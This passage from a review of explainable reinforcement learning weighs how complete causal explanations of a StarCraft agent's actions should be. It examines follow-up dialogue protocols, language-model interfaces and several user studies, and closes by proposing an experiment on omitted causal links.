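The method needs a model of the person to predict what they will find surprising, and in the experiment the researchers created that model by withholding facts. With an action influence model, the program could explain in stages without a model of the person, because each arrow is labelled with the action that makes it operate. The program could explain an arrow the first time the agent takes that action. In the six-level chain from workers to destroyed buildings, when the agent first trained a worker, a viewer would hear that workers bring in money; when it first built barracks, that barracks cost money; and when it first trained soldiers, that barracks produce them. By the first attack, the viewer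 would have heard the whole chain.

An experienced player would have to sit through links they already know. Staging also delays the answer for someone who wants to know now why the agent trained a worker. If the agent loses before it builds barracks, that person never gets the rest of the explanation.

### A short answer, then follow-up questions

A program can give a brief answer immediately, then let the explainee ask for more. In *A Grounded Interaction Protocol for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019) labeled what people did at each point in 398 real explanation dialogues and turned the common sequences into a protocol for such conversations. The dialogues included journalists' interviews, chatbot transcripts, question-and-answer sessions on Reddit and US Supreme Court hearings.

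A dialogue begins with a question or an explanation. After a question, the explainer either explains or asks for clarification. The explainee can then acknowledge the explanation, dispute it or ask a follow-up question. A follow-up question leads to further explanation of the same topic, and this can repeat. A dispute starts an argument within the dialogue, and the argument ends when someone accepts a point or counters it. A question on a new topic starts a new dialogue.

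In a test of the protocol, 14 people played a computer version of Ticket to Ride, a board game about building railways. An assistant used the opponent's eye movements and past moves to predict which routes the opponent would build. The players could discuss these predictions with the assistant by text, unaware that a person was writing its replies. Of the 101 dialogues, 96 followed the protocol. The other five didn't because exchanges overlapped, for example when a player started arguing before an earlier exchange had finished. The person writing the replies was instructed to follow the protocol, so only the players could depart from it. The study shows that people's questions fit the protocol, but it didn't measure whether they understood the answers better.

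The protocol determines when to explain further, but not what to add. For a minimally complete explanation, the causal graph can supply the missing part. Take the six-level chain again:

workers (12) → income (600) → barracks (2) → ally units (22) → destroyed units (10) → destroyed buildings (7)

A viewer asks why the agent trained a worker. The program gives the three-item explanation that the agent wants more workers because destroying enemy units lets it destroy enemy buildings. The viewer asks, "So the workers fight?" This is a follow-up, so the program stays in the same dialogue and looks for what it left out between workers and destroyed units. The graph has no arrow from workers to destroyed units, so the answer is no. The variable directly before destroyed units is ally units, so the program adds only that link and replies, "No, the army does the fighting. The agent has 22 army units,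 and more workers help it build a larger army."

The explanation now has four items instead of three. If the viewer replies "I see", the dialogue ends without the program mentioning income or barracks. If they ask how workers help to build an army, the program adds income next. Either way, the reply shows where the viewer's knowledge ran out, so the program doesn't need to test them first. It could also record that they now know about the army and leave it out next time.

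This only works if the viewer notices that something is missing. The newcomer who concludes that workers fight has an explanation that seems to make sense, so they have no reason to ask. The first answer therefore shouldn't suggest a false link. "More workers eventually lead to a larger army" is no longer than the original and would prevent this misunderstanding.

### Letting a language model conduct the conversation

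A fixed protocol needs some way to recognize what a person is asking. Language models can do this for questions in ordinary words, including follow-ups such as "why not?" that depend on what came before. In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026) built a system in which one language model translates a question into a formal query, a planning program calculates the answer, and another language model puts the answer into a sentence. If someone asks how to find time to cook dinner, the planner might find that cooking conflicts with a child's sports match, and the system would reply that they would need to cancel the match.

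They compared this with a template interface in a study of 131 people, who planned a family's afternoon from 19 possible activities. The activities were worth different numbers of points and couldn't all fit. The 65 people in the template group chose from set questions and received set sentences as answers. The 66 people in the language-model group could type questions or click on suggested ones. Both interfaces used the same planning program, which didn't have the activities' point values.

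| | Templates | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Average score (maximum 27) | 20.5 | 20.8 |
| Reached the maximum | 9 of 65 | 10 of 66 |
| Time (minutes) | 14.0 | 13.9 |
| Questions asked | 22.8 | 11.4 |

The language model didn't significantly improve people's plans, although they rated its explanations as significantly more helpful. They asked half as many questions with it, but one question could cover several activities, and their average of 11.4 questions led to about 42 queries to the planner. The language model therefore saved people effort in asking questions but didn't reduce the work needed to answer them.

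In the language-model group, people who asked more questions tended to get higher scores (r = 0.33), but there was no such relationship in the template group. Fouilhé and colleagues take this as a sign that the conversations helped those who used them most. But people chose how much to ask, so more capable or more motivated participants may have asked more. The study also measured how well people planned rather than whether they understood an agent's action, so it applies to reinforcement learning only by analogy.

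In a pilot study, lay users often struggled to think of questions and asked only a narrow range. The researchers therefore added a language model that suggests up to three questions at each step, and these suggestions made up 62% of the questions asked in the language-model group. A program for StarCraft could generate suggestions from the variables left out of its explanation, such as "How do more workers lead to destroyed units?" Just seeing that question might make the newcomer doubt that workers fight. But suggestions also steer what people ask. The language-model group mostly asked whether they could fit in more activities, probably because the system often suggested that question.

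Half of the conversations ended after one question and one answer. Some of these people presumably had what they needed, but if the first answer only becomes clear through follow-up questions, others will be left with an incomplete explanation.

The model translated questions fairly reliably, identifying both the type of question and its subject correctly in 91 of the 100 questions checked. The study used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from April 2025, so newer models may well do better. Fouilhé and colleagues didn't check whether the model's summaries of the planner's results were correct. Errors in summaries are more dangerous, because a false detail in fluent text is hard to spot, while a misunderstood question often produces an obviously irrelevant answer.

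A language model trained on text about StarCraft could give the viewer the explanation that the agent produced a worker to repair damaged buildings. Workers can do this in the full game, but the six-level graph contains no such link, and there is no evidence that this agent produces workers for that purpose. The study of rescue agents by Zhang, Guo and colleagues showed that explainees cannot be relied on to notice such invented causes.

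The program could instead split the text into causal claims and check each one against the graph before showing the text. The claim about repairs would fail because the graph has no matching arrow. But the check would also delete true statements that the graph lacks, such as that barracks require a depot. Testing claims on the agent's policy, as Kim, Mun and colleagues did, avoids relying on the graph but takes extra computation for every answer.

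## Testing whether an explanation is the right size

Checking an explanation against the causal graph or the agent's policy can show that it is true, but testing whether it gives a person enough information requires a study with people. Such studies are uncommon. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of 74 papers on explainable reinforcement learning, only 16 of which included a user study.

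### What each measure can miss

Most studies of how well people understand an agent use task prediction, which has the advantage that predictions, unlike opinions, can be checked against what the agent does. But a participant can often predict an attack from the size of the army on the screen, without knowing the agent's reasons. A newcomer who mistakenly thinks that workers fight may also correctly predict that the agent will train one. Towers and colleagues add that these agents learn to maximize reward over a whole episode, so predicting a single action tests only part of what there is to understand.

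Satisfaction questionnaires ask people to rate an explanation, for example on whether it seems complete or detailed enough. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that such ratings show people's opinions but not whether the explanation helps them do anything. They want researchers to measure behavior as well, for instance when people debug an agent or work alongside it. *XRL-Bench* (2024) warns that relying too heavily on human judgments can favor persuasive explanations. This is a particular problem when testing a rule that shortens explanations, because people tend to prefer simple ones. The benchmark measures fidelity and stability without human participants, but those measures can't show whether an explanation is too long for the person reading it.

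Trust is hard to interpret without knowing how good the agent is, because a good explanation should make people trust an agent less if it plays badly.

The most direct measure is to ask people whether an explanation has too little detail, too much, or about the right amount. But people notice surplus detail more easily than the absence of something they never knew. The newcomer who wrongly concludes that workers fight would probably call the explanation "about right". Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025) argue in *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* that explanations should anticipate the false conclusions people draw about what is left unsaid. A study of shortened explanations therefore needs to ask about those conclusions directly.

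### The 2020 study with 120 people

Madumal and colleagues tested their explanations on 120 people from the United States, recruited through Amazon's crowdsourcing site, Mechanical Turk. Participants first learned to recognize the StarCraft agent's actions and had to pass a test on them. They then watched five 15-second clips from a game. After each clip, they could ask as many "why?" and "why not?" questions as they liked, and they rated the explanations.

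Participants then completed eight prediction tasks, each with a new 10-second clip. They chose one of three descriptions of what the agent would do next or answered "I don't know". In four tasks, they had already seen the causal chain behind the agent's behavior, but with different values. In the other four, the behavior was new, but they could work it out by combining chains from different clips. A correct prediction earned two points, "I don't know" one point and a wrong prediction none, for a maximum of 16. At the end, participants rated their trust in the agent.

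The researchers divided the participants evenly among four conditions:

| Condition | What participants received | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract causal | Explanations from the action influence model | 10.90 |
| Detailed causal | The same, from a graph that also included atomic actions | 10.20 |
| Relevant variables | Statements that an action is likely to increase some variable, based on a template by Khan and colleagues | 8.97 |
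| None | The video alone | 8.53 |

An overall test found significant differences between the conditions (p = 0.003). These are the comparisons between pairs:

| Pair | Difference in points | 95% interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract causal and none | 2.40 | 0.53 to 4.27 | 0.006 |
| Abstract causal and relevant variables | 1.97 | 0.10 to 3.83 | 0.034 |
| Detailed causal and none | 1.67 | −0.20 to 3.53 | 0.097 |
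| Detailed causal and relevant variables | 1.23 | −0.63 to 3.10 | 0.316 |
| Abstract and detailed causal | 0.73 | −1.13 to 2.60 | 0.735 |
| Relevant variables and none | 0.43 | −1.43 to 2.30 | 0.930 |

Only the first two differences are significant. The paper's text swaps their p-values, but a reanalysis later in the same paragraph matches the table. The 2.4-point advantage over no explanation equals about 1.2 more correct predictions out of eight. Participants did slightly worse on the new behavior than on the familiar behavior.

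Participants' ratings did not fully match how well they predicted. They rated abstract causal explanations significantly higher than relevant-variable explanations for completeness, sufficiency and satisfaction, by between 0.7 and 1.0 points on a five-point scale. Ratings for abstract causal explanations differed significantly from those for the video alone only in sufficiency. Ratings of understanding did not differ significantly in either comparison, although participants who received abstract causal explanations made the best predictions. Relevant-variable explanations got slightly lower average ratings than the video alone on all four scales, even though participants who received them predicted slightly better.

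None of the four trust ratings (confident, predictable, reliable and safe) differed significantly. Madumal and colleagues suggest that people may need more interaction before they trust an agent, or that their agent was "simply not a trustworthy Starcraft II player". If the agent was untrustworthy, unchanged trust would be the right response.

### Why it does not settle the trade-off

The study supports causal explanations over two alternatives, but it doesn't show how long they should be. The comparison between the abstract and detailed versions comes closest to testing length. Its interval runs from an advantage of about 1.1 points for the detailed version to 2.6 for the abstract one, so either could be better by more than half a prediction. The two versions also came from different graphs. Adding atomic actions divides the agent's behavior more finely but doesn't restore the links that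 the rule removed from a chain.

The chains in the StarCraft graph are too short for the rule to cut, so the "abstract" explanations that participants received were also complete chains.

The program showed each explanation with a picture of the relevant part of the graph, so longer chains alone wouldn't have fixed the experiment. If the text had left out income or barracks, a participant might still have found them in the picture. The picture may also account for some of the benefit the study attributes to causal explanations.

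The scoring also makes the results harder to interpret. Someone who learned nothing and answered "I don't know" eight times would score 8, only half a point less than the average without explanations. Guessing among three actions would score about 5.3. When the researchers gave no points for "I don't know", the averages fell by at most 0.1, so participants gave this answer only about six times in 960 predictions. The significant differences therefore don't depend on the scoring. Participants without explanations did better than chance, getting about 53% of their predictions right, compared with about 68% for those with abstract causal explanations.

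Measuring participants' prior knowledge might have shown which links each of them needed, but the study only asked them to rate their own experience of StarCraft II. The average rating was 2.02 out of 5, and experience did not correlate significantly with scores (p = 0.45). Madumal and colleagues suggest that their scenario differed too much from the standard game for experience to help. Self-ratings also don't show whether someone knows a particular link, such as the one from depots to a larger army. The later study of distal explanations, with 90 participants, added information to the 2020 explanations, so it didn't test this cut either.

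### Full, contrastive or no explanation

Winikoff compared explanations that did differ in length. His contrastive explanations leave out the factors that the agent's action shares with the foil. He randomly assigned participants to receive full explanations, contrastive ones or none. Everyone read three scenarios about the pancake robot and three about the rescue drone. Of 161 responses, he excluded 30 because the participants failed one or both attention checks and another 27 because their answers about trust were inconsistent, leaving 104.

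People who received contrastive explanations trusted both systems more than people who received full ones. Median trust on a five-point scale was 3.5 versus 3.0 for the pancake robot (p = 0.009) and 3.67 versus 3.17 for the drone (p = 0.042). They were also more confident that the system had done the right thing in the first two pancake scenarios. They felt they understood the system better in only one of the six scenarios (p = 0.041), and one such result in six tests could easily be due to chance.

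Participants judged whether the level of detail was too little, about right or too much. The group given the shorter explanations did not answer significantly differently from the other group in any scenario. Ratings of quality didn't differ either. Each participant had seen only one kind of explanation at that point, and having nothing to compare it with may have made these ratings less sensitive.

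Full explanations also did no better than no explanation. In two scenarios, people who received full explanations were significantly less confident that the system had acted correctly (p = 0.010 and 0.012). Their median trust was also lower, though not significantly. Winikoff gives their medians as 3.0 for the robot and 3.17 for the drone in one passage and reverses them in another, but both values are below the medians without explanations, 3.33 and 3.5.

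He suspects that explanations that are too long or complex can reduce confidence. He also cites an earlier study in which explanations made people less likely to follow a system's recommendations, possibly because the explanations repeated things people already knew. Both ideas fit the view that surplus information does harm, but this experiment can't separate its effect from those of other differences between the texts, because a contrastive explanation is shorter than a full one and also answers a narrower question.

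Full explanations lowered confidence in two scenarios, the robot turning the pancake and the drone heading for its charger. These were also the two scenarios in which participants preferred full explanations when they saw both kinds side by side at the end of the survey. People can therefore prefer an explanation that makes others less confident in the system. A study that measured only preference would have reached the opposite conclusion about the explanation's length from one that measured only confidence.

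More confidence was a good result because the systems had acted correctly. The experiment didn't include a system that made mistakes, so it can't show whether contrastive explanations help people decide when to trust a system or just make them trust it more. Participants' general trust in technology also correlated with their trust in the robot (ρ = 0.52) and the drone (ρ = 0.38), so a trust questionnaire partly measures trust that people had before the explanation. Because participants didn't have to predict what the systems would do, the study also can't show whether contrastive explanations left out something people needed.

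### Experiments that change the length

The music study by Kulesza and colleagues did vary completeness directly. Participants understood the system better with more complete explanations, and they also found these explanations more worth the effort of reading. A longer explanation can therefore seem less of a burden if the extra information is useful.

Other experiments lengthen explanations without adding useful information. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018) describes a fictional system that recommended meals or medicines to aliens. Each explanation was a list of if-then rules with 2, 6 or 10 lines. Participants read an alien's circumstances, the rules and a recommendation, then decided whether the recommendation followed from the rules. Because the recommendations were for aliens, participants could not rely on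 what they already knew about food or medicine.

After exclusions, 88 people completed the length experiment with meals and 73 with medicines. Each additional line added three to four seconds, so ten lines took about half a minute longer than two. Satisfaction fell by roughly 1.3 to 1.5 points out of ten over the same range. Accuracy fell only slightly as explanations got longer, most clearly for medicines (p = 0.0001). Narayanan and colleagues had expected difficulty to appear mainly as extra time, because they asked participants to put accuracy before speed.

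A follow-up, *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019), added two tasks, in which participants predicted the system's recommendation or judged whether a change in the alien's circumstances would change the answer. The researchers recruited 900 people and analyzed results from 367. Introducing more new concepts added around 20 seconds to response times, compared with around 10 for more or longer lines, and repeating terms made little difference. None of these variations significantly affected accuracy. Questions about a change in circumstances took longer than predictions and produced more errors, so the choice of question can affect scores more than the explanation does.

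These results suggest that counting variables is a poor way to measure the size of a causal explanation. An experienced StarCraft player already knows what a supply depot is, while a newcomer has to learn it, so the same three-variable explanation can be longer for the newcomer. Lage and colleagues also found that people took longer with rules that named a new concept and referred to it later than with rules that spelled it out each time. Grouping several links under a new term, such as "economy" for workers and income, may therefore shorten the text without saving the reader any time.

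In the follow-up, participants were generally more satisfied when they finished faster. Lage and colleagues point out that this may have nothing to do with understanding, because crowdsourcing participants earn more per hour when they finish sooner and may prefer whatever lets them do so.

Both experiments measure only the harm from extra information, because even the shortest list contained everything participants needed to answer the question. The results therefore can't justify leaving income or barracks out of an explanation for someone who doesn't know about them.

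Length can also affect trust in the opposite direction from what Winikoff's study found. Narayanan and colleagues describe earlier work on systems that advise doctors, in which overly detailed explanations increased trust but led to over-reliance, while short or absent explanations prevented over-reliance but reduced trust. Trust doesn't rise or fall consistently with length, so researchers can't use trust alone to find the right length.

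### Recent comparisons for reinforcement learning agents

Towers and colleagues replaced task prediction with goal identification. They trained four agents to play MsPacman, rewarding one for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, one for surviving, and one for losing a life as quickly as possible. Participants saw a moment from a game with an explanation of the agent's decision, then chose which of the four goals it was pursuing. Each of the 100 participants answered four questions for each of four explanation methods.

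| Explanation | Correct | Self-rated understanding (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar situation from the agent's training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Text and chart of expected rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Picture highlighting what most influenced the next action | 22.5% | 3.23 |

Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The two methods that describe the future did best, although most of the second method's advantage came from one goal. Only the agent whose goal was to lose a life had negative rewards, so participants could recognize it from the minus sign.

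Participants' ratings of how well they understood each explanation were a poor guide to their accuracy. They thought they understood the description of the next action almost as well as the video, but they did barely better with it than by guessing. Of the 48 answers they were "very confident" about after reading that description, only 21% were right. They rated the chart of future rewards lowest for understanding, although it had the second-highest accuracy. The survey had no attention checks after the initial comprehension questions. Some participants also said they found the explanations or the task confusing, so better instructions might have raised the scores.

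Goal identification would be too easy a test for minimally complete explanations, because they state the goal. A participant who read "the goal is to destroy enemy buildings" could pick the right answer without understanding anything about depots. The four methods also differed in medium and in the information they gave, so their ranking doesn't show how much of a causal chain an explanation should include.

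In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026) studied teams of agents that each see only part of their surroundings. Their method explains when agents perform a task, why they don't, and what they do next. It also separates conditions that must hold from those that may. The comparison method explains each agent separately and merges the results, which can produce a very long list. In a simulated rescue with nine agents and seven tasks, the comparison method's explanations contained 54 conditions, while the new method's contained 11.

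In a study with 21 people and a smaller rescue task, participants answered significantly more questions correctly with the new explanations, for all three types of question. They also rated these explanations higher on all seven scales and didn't take longer to respond. A second study tested summaries of the whole team's behavior on 20 people. On average, participants answered 4.25 of six questions correctly with the new summaries and 3.1 with the old ones. They rated the new summaries higher only for completeness, although they had seen their scores before giving their ratings.

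The new explanations added uncertain conditions and information about how agents depend on one another, and they left out conditions that didn't matter. Boggess and colleagues show that an explanation can become more compact and more useful at the same time, but they don't show which of these changes helped.

### A test of omitted links

An experiment on the 2020 rule needs a chain with something to cut, such as the six-level one from workers to destroyed buildings. All participants would watch the same agent and ask why it trained a worker. They would receive text only, without a picture of the graph, and couldn't ask follow-up questions. The researchers would then vary only which variables the explanation mentions:

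| Version | Variables mentioned |
|---|---|
| Complete | Workers, income, barracks, ally units, destroyed units, destroyed buildings |
| 2020 rule | Workers, destroyed units, destroyed buildings |
| Same length, different link | Workers, ally units, destroyed buildings |
| 2020 rule with padding | Workers, destroyed units, destroyed buildings and three true but irrelevant facts |
| None | – |

The second and third versions are equally long, so a difference in their results would come from which link they keep. The complete and padded versions are also the same length, so comparing them would show what the omitted links contribute apart from length. Comparing the padded version with the 2020 rule would show how much harm surplus facts do.

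A quiz before the explanation would test whether each participant knows each of the five links. It should include false links, such as one from workers directly to destroyed units, so that participants can't infer the chain from the questions. A better approach would be to invent a new game, as in the experiments with aliens, and teach some of the links to a random half of the participants. This would separate knowledge of the links from general skill at games. Everyone would need to learn the names of all the variables first, because otherwise the complete explanation would contain more new concepts as well as more links.

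The prediction tasks have to include situations where the missing link changes the answer. Suppose the enemy approaches the agent's base, and the agent has 12 workers and no army. Someone who thinks workers fight would expect the agent to attack with them. Another question could be whether training more workers would enlarge the army if the agent had lost its barracks and couldn't rebuild them. Participants would also say whether they agree with statements such as "workers destroy enemy units" and how confident they are. They would rate detail and satisfaction last, so that the ratings don't prompt them to look for gaps.

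The most important result would be whether the effect of leaving out a link depends on whether the participant already knew it. Suppose the shares of correct answers turned out as follows (the numbers are invented):

| | Link stated | Link left out |
|---|---|---|
| Participant didn't know it | 70% | 50% |
| Participant knew it | 80% | 84% |

Leaving out the link lowers the scores of people who didn't know it by 20 percentage points and raises everyone else's by 4. If half the participants didn't know it, the average score falls by 8 points. If only one in ten didn't know it, the average rises by 1.6 points (0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 20). Two studies that didn't measure prior knowledge could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same explanation, even if both did everything else correctly.

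Such an experiment would have to be much larger than the one in 2020. With 30 people per group, the interval around each difference extended about 1.9 points either way. Each group would need nearly 200 people for a difference as small as the 0.73 points between the abstract and detailed versions to just reach significance, and testing whether an effect depends on prior knowledge usually takes more. The researchers could use fewer people by giving each participant several unrelated games with different versions of the explanation.

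If the complete version did no better than the 2020 rule even among people who didn't know the omitted links, that would be good evidence for the rule. If it did better only among those people, the rule would suit experienced players but not newcomers. If the version that mentions the army beat the 2020 rule at the same length, the problem would be which link the rule chooses, and a program could correct that without lengthening the explanation.
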